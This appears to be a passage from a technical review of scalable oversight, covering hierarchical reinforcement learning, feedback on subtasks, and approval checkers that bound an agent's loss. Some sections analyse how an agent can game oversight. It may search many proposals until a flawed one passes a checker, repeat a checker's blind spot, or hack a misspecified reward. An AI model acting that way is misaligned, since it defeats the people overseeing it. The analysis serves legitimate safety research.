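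BEACON judges the steps in a stretch by comparing them only with runs that reached the same milestone, so a good early step loses less credit when something goes wrong later. The method assumes that what happens after a milestone depends mainly on the state at that point, not on how the agent got there. This is reasonable for picking up an object in a text simulator. But BEACON's rules recognise only that a milestone was reached, so two runs that reach it in different states earn the same kind of credit.

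### Reviewing a plan before it runs

A person can also read the whole list of subgoals before the agent starts. Wang and colleagues built a version of their web agent that consults such a list as it works, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent. The model wrote the list and tracked its own progress without human review, but a person could have reviewed the list because it was in plain language.

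Such a review can sometimes catch little. In one of the failed runs they analysed, the task was to find where in Pennsylvania *The Chair* was filmed. A good plan has two subgoals: find the right Wikipedia page to identify the college, then look the college up on a map. The agent instead opened the page for a 2007 film with the same title and never recovered. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the plan, because the mistake came in carrying it out.

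In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with language-model agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers examined the effect of involving people at each stage. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily misjudged how far to trust an agent whose plan merely looked plausible, so their trust is a poor measure of whether a review has worked.

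Whether review raises accuracy depends on how often people fix flawed plans and how often they spoil sound ones. For example, a reviewer might fix half of all flawed plans but spoil one sound plan in ten.

| Sound plans before review | Flawed plans fixed, per 100 plans | Sound plans spoiled, per 100 plans | Sound plans after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 74% |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 82% |
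| 95% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88% |

The same reviewer helps when fewer than 83 per cent of the planner's original plans are sound and does harm above that level, so a benefit found with one agent may not hold for its successor. A count of sound plans also treats all mistakes as equal. With the strongest planner in the table, the reviewer spoils nearly four sound plans for each flawed one it fixes. Review could still be worthwhile for payments, where a flawed plan may send money to the wrong account and a spoiled one may only cause a delay.

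## Can feedback on short pieces train a policy whose whole output nobody can judge?

Le and colleagues needed an expert to judge the final result of every run, but when a result takes too long to read, people can judge only short pieces of the work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning for such cases, because the top level makes few choices and a person might be able to reward each one directly. Researchers have since tried training on short pieces in tasks that involve whole novels, and have worked out mathematically when such training should succeed.

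### Summarising novels from short passages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. Their labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one short summarising task took. In the time needed for 100,000 short tasks, the labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

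A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and summarised each group, repeating this until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level for context. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries. A second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. Each summary was a separate training episode, and no reward passed between levels.

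The labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had just read. At the higher levels, that text was a set of summaries, which might already contain mistakes.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but the model's were significantly worse on average.

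Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the separate pieces at any level, because mistakes in lower-level summaries carried into the higher ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was for marriage. A labeller who saw only that passage might well have accepted the mistake.

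Training at every level did not solve this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain the drop. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, which made feedback at the higher levels noisier.

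### A bonus for ending in the right place

Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem mathematically, without experiments. In their model, a task has Hₕ high-level steps, each a subtask of Hₗ low-level steps, and people can reliably judge only sequences no longer than the larger of Hₕ and Hₗ. With ten subtasks of ten steps each, the whole task takes 100 steps, but people can reliably judge at most ten at a time. Their example is a long essay, in which a manager picks the arguments and workers write them out. A reader can judge the outline or a single argument, but not the whole essay.

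A person scores each low-level step from 0 to 1, so a subtask can earn up to 10 and the whole task up to 100. Each of the manager's choices also names the exact state in which the subtask should end. A worker that cared only about its own ten steps might earn a high score and finish somewhere useless, with up to 90 points still to earn. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus, κ, which the worker receives only if its last step lands on the subgoal:

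κ = max(2 × Hₕ × Hₗ, C)

In the ten-by-ten case, the bonus for reaching the doorway is 200 points. Suppose a careful crossing of a room earns 7 points and always ends at the doorway, while a hasty one earns 9 but misses the doorway one time in twenty. Without the bonus, the worker scores higher with the hasty crossing. With the bonus, the careful crossing is worth 207 points and the hasty one averages 9 + 0.95 × 200, or 199.

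The constant C is a bonus large enough that the best worker always reaches its subgoal, even when a shortcut would rarely miss it. If a shortcut gains 5 points and misses one time in a hundred, a bonus of 200 is too small, because the worker loses only 2 points on average from the misses. C would have to be more than 500 in this case. In practice, a designer would probably have to guess the value.

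This bonus depends on the full exit state, so it is stricter than most completion tests. If the subgoal includes a dry parcel, a courier with a wet one gets no bonus. Taken literally, the rule is too strict for an essay, because the state is the text so far and only one exact wording would earn the bonus. A designer could treat all adequate versions of an argument as the same state, but would then have to decide which differences to ignore.

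### How the algorithm learns from scores

Yan and Lipton's first algorithm, Hier-UCB-VI, assumes that a subtask is worth choosing until the scores suggest otherwise. With ten subtasks of ten steps, it works as follows:

1. Give every choice the manager could make the highest possible value, 100.
2. Before each run, work backwards from the last subtask to the first. For each subtask tried before, calculate an upper limit on what the best worker could earn there. This is the average score so far, plus a margin that shrinks with the number of attempts, minus a deduction for missed subgoals.
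3. Add the value of the subgoal state, as if the worker were certain to reach it. If the total is above 100, use 100.
4. Start the run, and always make the choice with the highest value. In each subtask, the current worker acts for ten steps and a person scores them.
5. Train the worker on these scores with a standard learning algorithm, and record their sum as the score for the manager's choice. Then return to step 2.

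Nobody scores the manager's plan, because its value is just the sum of the scores for the pieces.

In step 3, the manager assumes that workers succeed, because where they finish changes as they learn and any estimate of it would soon be out of date. The deduction in step 2 accounts for failures. With a bonus of 200, a worker that misses on a tenth of its attempts has 20 points deducted.

The margin in step 2 can require a great deal of feedback. One part of it is 420/√n after n attempts at a subtask, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that makes it larger. Even without that factor, this part stays above 10, the most a subtask can earn, until n reaches 1,764, and a person has to score every attempt. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, and an engineer would try smaller ones. But the guarantee mainly concerns how fast the losses shrink, and it does not establish that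 the amount of scoring is practical for people.

### Why the losses add up

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with what the best policy would have earned. Yan and Lipton prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most proportional to

Σ (regret of the worker in subtask i + Hₕ × Hₗ × √Nᵢ)

where the sum runs over the different subtasks and Nᵢ is the number of attempts at subtask i. Losses in separate subtasks therefore add up and do not multiply.

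The proof compares the best run with the actual one, subtask by subtask. A worker can lose reward within its own ten steps, or it can finish in the wrong state and harm later subtasks. The proof counts a loss of up to 200 points for finishing in the wrong state, with up to 100 for the true value of the rest of the task and up to 100 for the manager's error in estimating that value. But a worker that misses its subgoal also loses a bonus of at least 200. Its own regret therefore already accounts for the harm to later subtasks, so the proof needs no extra term for compounding mistakes.

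Suppose each of ten workers earns 0.1 less than it could and misses its subgoal once in 1,000 attempts. Each has an average regret of 0.1 + 0.001 × 200, or 0.3, so together they lose at most 3 points out of 100 per run, excluding losses from exploring. If they miss once in 100 attempts, the limit rises to 21 points. It is much better for errors to add up than to multiply, but the workers still have to be very reliable for the guarantee to be useful.

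With a standard learning algorithm for the workers, the upper limit on total regret grows with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve the limit on average regret per run. The limit also grows with the square root of the number of different subtasks. If the designer knows that all ten rooms are identical, one worker can handle them all, and the limit is about a third of what it would be for ten different rooms.

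The book summariser had no such protection. A rater who had seen only the passage could give a misleading summary a high rating, and no bonus depended on whether the summary contained the information needed at the next level.

### Why comparing pieces may not be enough

Many systems, including the book summariser, ask people which of two outputs is better instead of asking for a score. Yan and Lipton prove that comparing attempts at the same subtask can leave the manager unable to choose between subtasks, however many comparisons people make.

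Suppose an essay can use argument A or argument B. In one possible world, two versions of A are worth 7 and 6, and two versions of B are worth 3 and 2. In another, the values are swapped, so that A's versions are worth 3 and 2 and B's are worth 7 and 6. In the standard model of such comparisons, a reader picks the better version with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(difference in value))

which is 73 per cent for all four pairs. Readers who compare A with A and B with B will therefore give the same pattern of answers in both worlds. Whichever argument the manager picks, it loses 4 points in one of them.

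Scores would immediately show the difference between two plans. Without scores, someone has to compare plans that use different subtasks, such as two outlines, unless the qualities that separate the plans also vary between attempts at the same subtask. If plan A is better than plan B only because it cites more evidence, and evidence is worth the same everywhere, readers can show how much evidence is worth by comparing versions of A that cite more and less of it.

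Wu and colleagues could rely on comparisons within subtasks because a fixed program divided up each book, so no manager had to choose among subtasks. But the same model wrote the summaries at every level, so training had to balance quality at one level against quality at another. Their best model trained on the whole tree lost some quality at the lower levels in exchange for better summaries higher up. They could not have learned from comparisons within a level whether this trade was worthwhile.

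Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result for language models. A developer cannot tell from comparisons of answers to the same question whether it matters more to correct dangerous medical advice in one answer or to polish the style of two others. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better of two answers, and collected over 25,000 judgements. The labellers said this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new examples with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons.

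This suggests that numerical feedback can be affordable. But the labellers did not actually pay, and they judged short answers. Hier-UCB-VI needs a score for every step, on a scale that means the same thing in every subtask.

How finely a task should be divided also depends on the kind of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each run of H steps into m equal segments. If people give each segment a thumbs up or down, the bound on regret contains the factor e^(Hr/2m), where r is the largest possible reward per step. For 100 steps and an r of 0.1, this factor is 148 when people judge the whole run and 1.6 when they judge ten segments. The total reward of a long run can be so high or low that the run nearly always gets the same answer, which reveals little about the separate actions. If people instead give each segment a noisy total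 score, the number of segments hardly matters.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to tasks with very many states. For feedback given as a thumbs up or down, it also lets the algorithm choose where to divide a run, and equal segments give the best guarantee. But the analysis assumes that people can judge a segment wherever it starts and ends. A person watching a courier can probably judge a full crossing of a room, from doorway to doorway, more easily than the last half of one room and the first half of the next.

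### Judging a plan while the workers are still learning

When comparisons of pieces are not enough, Yan and Lipton's second algorithm, Hier-REGIME, also collects comparisons of plans. It first chooses the pairs of subtask attempts that should reveal the most about the reward, and a person says which attempt in each pair is better. It fits a reward model to these answers and uses the model to find the best worker for each subtask. It then keeps the workers fixed and repeats the process with pairs of plans.

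This algorithm needs a fairly accurate simulator to predict where each policy will lead. It also needs labellers to give enough weight to reaching subgoals. The designer cannot add 200 points to a comparison, so Yan and Lipton assume that instructions can make labellers weigh the subgoal that heavily. They did not test whether people could do this consistently.

A person comparing two outlines also has to imagine how well the workers will write them up. Suppose a bold outline would make an essay worth 9 if written perfectly but only 4 if written by the current workers, and a simpler outline would make one worth 7 if written perfectly and 6 if written by the current workers. Someone who assumes *ideal execution* picks the bold outline, while someone who assumes *current execution* picks the simpler one, which is the better choice for now.

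Judging plans by ideal execution is easier, because the labeller does not need to know anything about the workers. But it biases the learned reward, and the bias shrinks only as the workers get closer to ideal, however many plans are compared. The table shows how fast the remaining loss falls, leaving out constants, as the number of piece comparisons (Nₗ) and plan comparisons (Nₕ) grows.

| What people compare | Remaining loss | Increase in Nₗ needed to halve its term |
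|---|---|---|
| Pieces, and plans under ideal execution | Nₗ^(−1/4) + Nₕ^(−1/2) | 16 times |
| Pieces, and plans under current execution | Nₗ^(−1/2) + Nₕ^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Pieces only, where this is enough | Nₗ^(−1/2) | 4 times |

With 10,000 comparisons of pieces, the first term is 0.1 under ideal execution and 0.01 under current execution. Yan and Lipton recommend leaving out comparisons of plans where comparisons of pieces are enough.

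They do not say how a labeller would learn what the current workers can do, though they suggest help from AI. Hier-REGIME finishes training the workers before it collects feedback on plans, so the labeller would have to learn what only one set of workers can do. If the workers kept training, the labeller would have to keep updating that knowledge.

### When the assumptions fail

Both algorithms assume that for every subgoal, some worker is certain to reach it within the step limit. This assumption fails in the courier's building, where crossing room nine takes fifteen steps on one run in five because of a visitor. With a limit of ten steps, even the best worker would miss the doorway on those runs, but the manager would still value that choice as if it always succeeded. A limit of fifteen would solve this case, but not cases where a planner picks a subgoal that is behind a wall or does not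 exist.

The guarantees also assume that feedback on pieces is honest and accurate, apart from random noise. They measure regret using the labellers' scores, so they don't protect against bias in those scores. If labellers overrate confident prose by 0.1 per step, a confident essay can gain up to 10 points out of 100. The algorithm would then learn to write confidently, and more feedback would make it better at this.

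Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some pieces will remain hard to judge after a task is divided. They consider AI agents that research whether the next AI model is safe. One subtask might be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about the answer. Dividing the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how far this holds for such research.

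Combining the judgements can also be difficult. Yan and Lipton add up scores, but pieces of evidence often share a weakness. If ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if their errors are independent. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods for dividing up oversight do not handle shared weaknesses well.

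Some tasks may not divide into useful pieces. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using several specialists, each of whom can rule out some wrong answers. For example, a heart specialist may be able to say that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. The specialists all judge the same answer, each from their own field, so nobody has to break the task into steps.

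As with options, the learned policy can only be as good as the subgoals allow. The theorem measures regret only against policies that use the same subgoals, so a courier can have almost no regret even if all its listed doorways lie on a long route. Yan and Lipton show that an algorithm can also learn which of several sets of subgoals is best, but someone still has to supply a good set. They point out that people often can, since writers already plan essays as outlines.

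Developers now also get subgoals from models. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) used GPT-5.2-Codex to turn recorded computer sessions into about 76,000 lists of subtasks, then trained an open model to write such lists. GPT-5.2-Codex was given the whole session, including every action and screenshot, so its subtasks describe things that someone had done. That makes the subtasks more likely to be reachable, but they may also follow a poor route, even though GPT-5.2-Codex could mark unnecessary actions.

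Feedback on subtasks seems to help most on complicated tasks. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents to operate simulated apps, it made little consistent difference on simpler tasks but substantially raised success on the most complex ones. The extra training time it requires can also disappear on longer tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) has the model grade its own subtasks and retry its worst attempts. On three shorter tasks, each training step took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as in ordinary training. On a longer task, with simulated science experiments, it took 0.89 times as long, partly because retries could start from the point of failure. But no person grades the subtasks in this method, so the assumption of honest feedback depends on how well the model judges its own work.

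## How much harm can a wrong top-level estimate do when it may choose only approved subgoals?

Yan and Lipton's guarantee limits what an agent loses while it learns from honest scores. But a top-level estimate can still be wrong after training, and the agent will act on it. Two quantities limit the resulting loss: the largest error in the estimate, and the gap between the best available subgoal and the worst one the checker would approve.

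### When every estimate is off by at most e

Suppose the courier works without stopping and earns between 0 and 1 point at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted total is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. An error of one point is then 1 per cent of the possible range.

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) worked out how much value an agent that chooses single actions can lose because of such an error. Their proof also works for options that last at least k steps. Assume that the courier has correct reward and transition models for each option, finishes every option it starts, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Assume also that its estimates of V, the value under the best policy over the same options, are wrong by at most e.

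Take the state in which relying on the estimates costs the courier most, and call that loss L. Suppose the courier picks option b there, although option a is better. At worst, its estimate is e too low for the place where a ends and e too high for the place where b ends. Both places are at least k steps away, so discounting shrinks each error to γᵏe or less, and the choice costs at most 2γᵏe. The courier may choose badly again when b ends, but it cannot lose more than L from there, and discounting shrinks that loss too. Therefore

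L ≤ 2γᵏe + γᵏL, which gives L ≤ 2γᵏe / (1 − γᵏ)

We can call this the *error bound*. If e is 1 and the courier chooses single steps, the bound is 198, which is useless because the courier can lose at most 100 points. If every option lasts at least ten steps, the bound is 18.9.

A courier can lose this much. Suppose every junction has an east and a west corridor, each ten steps long. They lead to equally good junctions, but the east corridor earns 1.8 points more. If the courier always underrates the junction at the end of the east corridor by 1 point and overrates the one at the end of the west corridor by 1 point, it goes west every time. It loses 1.8 points per choice, or 18.8 in total after discounting.

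The shortest option on the list sets the bound. Adding one four-step side exit raises it from 18.9 to 48.8, and letting the courier interrupt its options can raise it back to 198. The bound also measures only how far the courier falls short of the best policy over the same options, and that policy may itself be poor.

Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in value can still mean failing at the task. The original courier, which earned 1 point for reaching the desk, had a starting value of 0.366. With ten-step options and an error of 0.02, the bound on the loss is 0.378, which is more than that starting value, so it doesn't rule out a courier that never arrives.

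Nobody can measure e directly without knowing the true best values. Singh and Yee suggest using δ, the largest gap between an estimate and its one-step update, because e is at most δ/(1 − γ). For options of at least ten steps, the limit is δ/(1 − γ¹⁰). With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 allows an error of up to 10 points with single steps but only about 1 point with ten-step options. This fits the combination-lock experiment, where two agents had similar training gaps but very different errors. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign.

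*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the single-step version of the error bound for agents that consider risk as well as average reward.

### When the estimate may be wrong by any amount

A checker can also limit the loss without relying on the estimate. Suppose the checker approves an option only if it is at most d worse than the best one available. This comparison includes everything that happens afterwards, assuming that the courier makes the best choices from then on. Each choice then costs at most d, and any further loss is again at most γᵏL:

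L ≤ d + γᵏL, which gives L ≤ d / (1 − γᵏ)

This *approval bound* does not depend on e, so it holds even if the courier picks the worst approved option every time. If d is 0.5 and every option lasts at least ten steps, the courier loses at most 5.2 points out of 100.

| Shortest option | Error bound, e = 1 | Approval bound, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 198 | 50 |
| 4 steps | 48.8 | 12.7 |
| 10 steps | 18.9 | 5.2 |
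| 20 steps | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 steps | 3.1 | 1.3 |

*How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) applies the same argument to single actions, summing the small losses from each step as a geometric series.

The division by 1 − γᵏ matters because small losses can repeat. Suppose the original courier is at the ninth doorway, where its value is 0.904, and the checker has approved "wait here for ten steps". One wait lowers the value by only 0.0865, which seems acceptable if someone is blocking the way. But a courier that overrates waiting may keep waiting forever and lose the full 0.904, which is the most the bound allows (0.0865/0.0956). Limiting the number of waits would prevent this, but the checker would then have to track earlier choices.

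Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, studied the same problem with the roles reversed. In their medical example, a program suggests several treatments and a doctor chooses among them, so the program has to guarantee a good result even if the doctor picks the worst suggestion each time. To calculate that worst result, they reversed the sign of every reward and found the best policy that uses only the suggested actions. A building manager could test a list of doorways similarly by training a simulated courier to do as badly as possible with it. This test needs an accurate simulator and a reward that reflects what the manager wants.

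Such lists can also help the people choosing from them. In a web navigation task, Milani Fard and Pineau found that people with hints of this kind did better than either people or the computer alone.

The error bound measures loss in the reward that the estimate predicts. If that reward comes from the label scanner at the tenth doorway, even a perfect estimate leads the courier to throw parcels. The approval bound does not depend on the courier's reward, so a checker can judge d by what the building manager wants. The bound then limits loss by that standard, even if the courier is trying to maximise scans. But the checker has to judge how the worker carries out each option as well as where it ends, because approving "tenth doorway" for a robot that carries its parcel gives no protection against one that throws it.

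### The checker now makes the long-run judgement

The approval bound is hard to use because d is hard to find. To know that a side exit is at most 0.5 points worse than the ninth doorway, the checker has to predict how the rest of the courier's work would go after each, which is the same long-run judgement that the top-level estimate was meant to provide.

Suppose the checker's rating of each option is wrong by at most c points, and the checker approves every option rated within t points of the highest rating. An approved option can then actually be up to t + 2c points worse than the best option, because the checker may overrate the approved one and underrate the best one. If t is 0.1, keeping d to 0.5 requires ratings accurate to within 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

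In the ten-step example, a courier whose estimate has an error of 1 can lose at most 1.8 points per choice, even without approval. Approval therefore improves the guarantee only if d is below 1.8. It's most likely to help when the checker knows something the courier doesn't, such as which corridor will be closed tomorrow. If the checker relies on the courier's value estimates, approval adds nothing.

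### Searching for a proposal that passes

The approval bound must hold for every subgoal that passes, so being right on average is not enough. Suppose the courier proposes 100 bad subgoals at one doorway, and the checker wrongly approves each with a probability of 1 per cent. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one bad subgoal passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

If the courier's estimate overrates bad subgoals, the courier will choose a bad one that passed the check instead of a good one. Over ten such doorways, it is almost certain to get at least one bad subgoal approved. To keep the chance of a bad approval at a single doorway to 1 per cent, the checker could wrongly approve only about one bad proposal in 10,000.

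Real mistakes are rarely independent. If the 100 proposals are near copies, the checker will probably accept or reject them together, and the chance stays closer to 1 per cent. But a proposal that exploits a lasting blind spot will work again on the next delivery, and the courier can learn to repeat it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that generate solutions until one passes a test. They show that accuracy has an upper limit, however much computing power is available, because some wrong solutions pass. Suppose a checker approves all good proposals and 1 per cent of bad ones. If one proposal in ten is good, 92 per cent of those approved are good. If one in a thousand is good, only 9 per cent of those approved are good, and generating more proposals does not change that share.

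Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when they took into account the harm done by wrong solutions that passed. A limit on proposals would also help the courier's checker. If the courier makes three bad proposals instead of 100, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 3 per cent. A list written before training is a stricter limit, because the courier can't add to it.

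### A doorway entered facing the wrong way

So far, the courier has known what each option will do. But the next crossing can depend on the state in which the previous one ended, as Jothimurugan and colleagues showed with a robot that cannot drive backwards.

Robust abstract value iteration calculates a lower and an upper value for each subgoal region the user has drawn. The lower value always assumes the least favourable state in the region, and the upper value assumes the most favourable. The planner then picks the option with the highest lower value.

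Suppose the courier can go through doorway A or doorway B, and the places beyond are equally good. After A, the next crossing takes 10 steps if the courier faces forwards and 20 if it has to turn round. After B, it always takes 14. The table shows the discount for each crossing.

| Doorway | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 |
| B | 0.99¹⁴ = 0.869 | 0.99¹⁴ = 0.869 |

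The cautious planner picks B. If the robot actually reaches A facing forwards nine times out of ten, A averages 0.896 and would have been the better choice.

Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that, with n regions, the cautious plan falls short of the best plan over the same options by at most

((1 − γ)ε_R + nε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − nε_T))

Here ε_T and ε_R measure how much an option's results can differ between two states in the same region. ε_T is the largest difference in the discounted chance of reaching a given region, and ε_R is the largest difference in the reward earned. The theorem requires nε_T to be less than 1 − γ and every reward to lie between 0 and 1.

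This condition is very strict for the courier. With ten regions and a discount factor of 0.99, ε_T must be below 0.001. One extra step to turn round lowers the discount from 0.904 to 0.895, a difference of 0.009, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The condition is strict because it allows for options that last one step and could end in any region. If each option takes at least ten steps and can end at only one doorway, the same argument limits the loss on a delivery to about 0.009/0.0956, or 0.09, which is a useful limit when the best plan is worth 0.366.

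A second theorem compares the cautious plan with the best policy that can use any action, not just the options. It assumes that moves have predictable results, that every route to the goal passes through the user's regions, and that the only reward is 1 point for entering the goal region. Because damage to parcels doesn't affect this reward, the theorem could hold even if the robot ruined every parcel.

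For practical use, Jothimurugan and colleagues built a second method with no such guarantee. It plans using the exit states that occur, records which exit states the new plan produces, then retrains the options and plans again. Without this repetition, the method did poorly in simulated mazes of 9 and 16 rooms, and robots often got stuck against walls at the edges of regions.

The size and position of the regions also mattered. Small squares in the doorways worked best. Squares of the same size in the middle of each room led to longer routes because the robot couldn't cut corners, and regions covering whole rooms did badly. This is a reason for a checker to define a subgoal narrowly enough that all the states that count as reaching it are about equally good for what comes next.

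### When the forecast for each step or option is wrong

The *simulation lemma* is a standard result about using an inaccurate model of the world. It limits how far the value of a policy in the model can be from its value in reality. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) replaced the usual limit with the smallest one that holds in every case. With rewards between 0 and 1, the old and new limits are

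ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

Here ε_R is the largest error in the model's rewards. The model assigns up to ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong next state at each step. The table assumes correct rewards and a discount factor of 0.99.

| Probability sent to the wrong state per step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
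| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The old proof adds a new error at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track the part of the forecast that is still right. If the model misplaces 1 per cent at each step, at least about 37 per cent of the forecast (0.99¹⁰⁰) is still right after 100 steps.

An agent that picks the best policy in its model can lose up to twice the new limit, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. So a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step guarantees almost nothing over this horizon. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound for agents whose model and value estimates are both wrong. Even with perfect value estimates, errors of 0.01 in the model's rewards and transition probabilities raise this bound to 101 points out of 100.

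Lobel and Parr also apply their method to options that differ slightly from ideal ones, as when a trained worker does not do exactly what its option specifies. With 11 high-level states and an error of 0.001 in the discounted chance of reaching each one, the limit falls from 110 points to 50. This is much better, but the worker still has to be very accurate.

In *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) considered a planner that assumes each option will do what its designer intended. Their bound grows with the difference between intended and actual results, but it is better for long options than for single actions. They also let the agent ignore options that are unlikely to work in its current state. A simulated taxi, for example, need not consider dropping off a passenger it hasn't picked up. Unlike a checker's approval, this filter only predicts whether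 an option will achieve its intended result, which may still be undesirable.

The simulation lemma can also apply when the target is wrong, because it doesn't matter why two reward functions differ. If the measured reward is always within 0.01 of the real worth of a step, the best policy for the measured reward loses at most 2 points of real worth out of 100. But when the scanner gives a full point for a broken vase, the error is as large as the reward, and the lemma gives no useful bound.

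### Subgoals the manager cannot name

Even with a perfect estimate, a manager may be unable to specify the best behaviour as a subgoal. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) compares the best manager that gives subgoals in a compressed form, such as a position without the state of the parcel, with one that can call for any behaviour lasting c steps.

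The comparison depends on how closely the worker can reproduce each behaviour when it receives the most suitable subgoal. For each of the c steps, take the share of probability that the worker puts on the wrong states. If a weighted average of these shares is never more than ε, the loss is at most

2γR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)) × ε

where R is the largest possible reward per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an R of 1, the multiplier is 19,800 for single steps and about 2,070 for ten steps. An ε of 0.001 therefore allows a loss of 19.8 points with single steps but only 2.1 with ten.

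In the ten-step case, 91 per cent of the weight in ε falls on the exit state, because everything that happens later depends on it. Suppose the manager would choose a crossing that always keeps the parcel dry, but it can specify only the doorway as a subgoal, and the worker's usual crossing wets one parcel in twenty. That difference at the exit alone raises the bound to about 95 points. The real loss might be much smaller, because the bound also covers the case where the reward depends entirely on whether the parcel stays dry.

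This bound assumes only that the reward depends on the state and never exceeds R in magnitude, so it applies to both the building manager's real preferences and the scanner's reward if both meet those conditions. But it shows only that a good top-level manager could express nearly the best plan through its subgoals. A top-level manager trained on the scanner's reward would use the same subgoals to get parcels scanned.

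Nachum and colleagues also used the bound to design a method for training the compressed form. In a simulated maze, the learned form recovered something close to the robot's position on the floor from images alone. When the robot had to push a block, it responded more to the block's position than to the robot's. This suited the task, since the reward depended mainly on the block, but it would have given a checker less information about where the robot went.

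### When a restricted list makes a wrong reward safe

Without a checker who judges real worth, none of these bounds makes it safe to optimise a badly wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues show that restricting the agent's policies can sometimes make this safe, because two rewards that are hackable over all policies may rank a smaller set of policies in compatible ways.

Their cleaning robot also shows how this could work for a list of milestones. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans. This simple count is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the count becomes hackable, since the attic and bedroom earn 2 points but are worth only 2.5. Now suppose the owner approves only plans that include the kitchen:

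| Approved plan | Points earned | Real worth |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Kitchen and attic | 2 | 4 |
| Kitchen and bedroom | 2 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 5.5 |

A plan with more points is never worth less than one with fewer, so the count is safe to use again. The owner only had to know that the kitchen mattered most, which is far easier than writing a perfect reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some simplified or altered reward is safe even though it doesn't rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. A courier that makes ten choices, each from three approved options, has 59,049 possible plans, so its set of policies is finite if its workers are fixed and it never chooses at random. But the theorem shows only that a safe reward exists, and checking whether a particular reward is safe still requires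 comparing it with the true one over the whole set.

Random choices can undo this safety. Suppose the courier has three plans:

| Plan | Measured value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Careful crossing | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Hasty crossing | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Long detour | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both columns rank the plans in the same order, but a courier that tosses a coin between the careful crossing and the detour averages 0.335 in both. The hasty crossing gets a higher measured reward than the coin toss, although the coin toss is really better. The two rewards are therefore hackable once the courier can randomise. The harm is limited in this example, because a courier that fully maximises the measured reward still picks the careful crossing.

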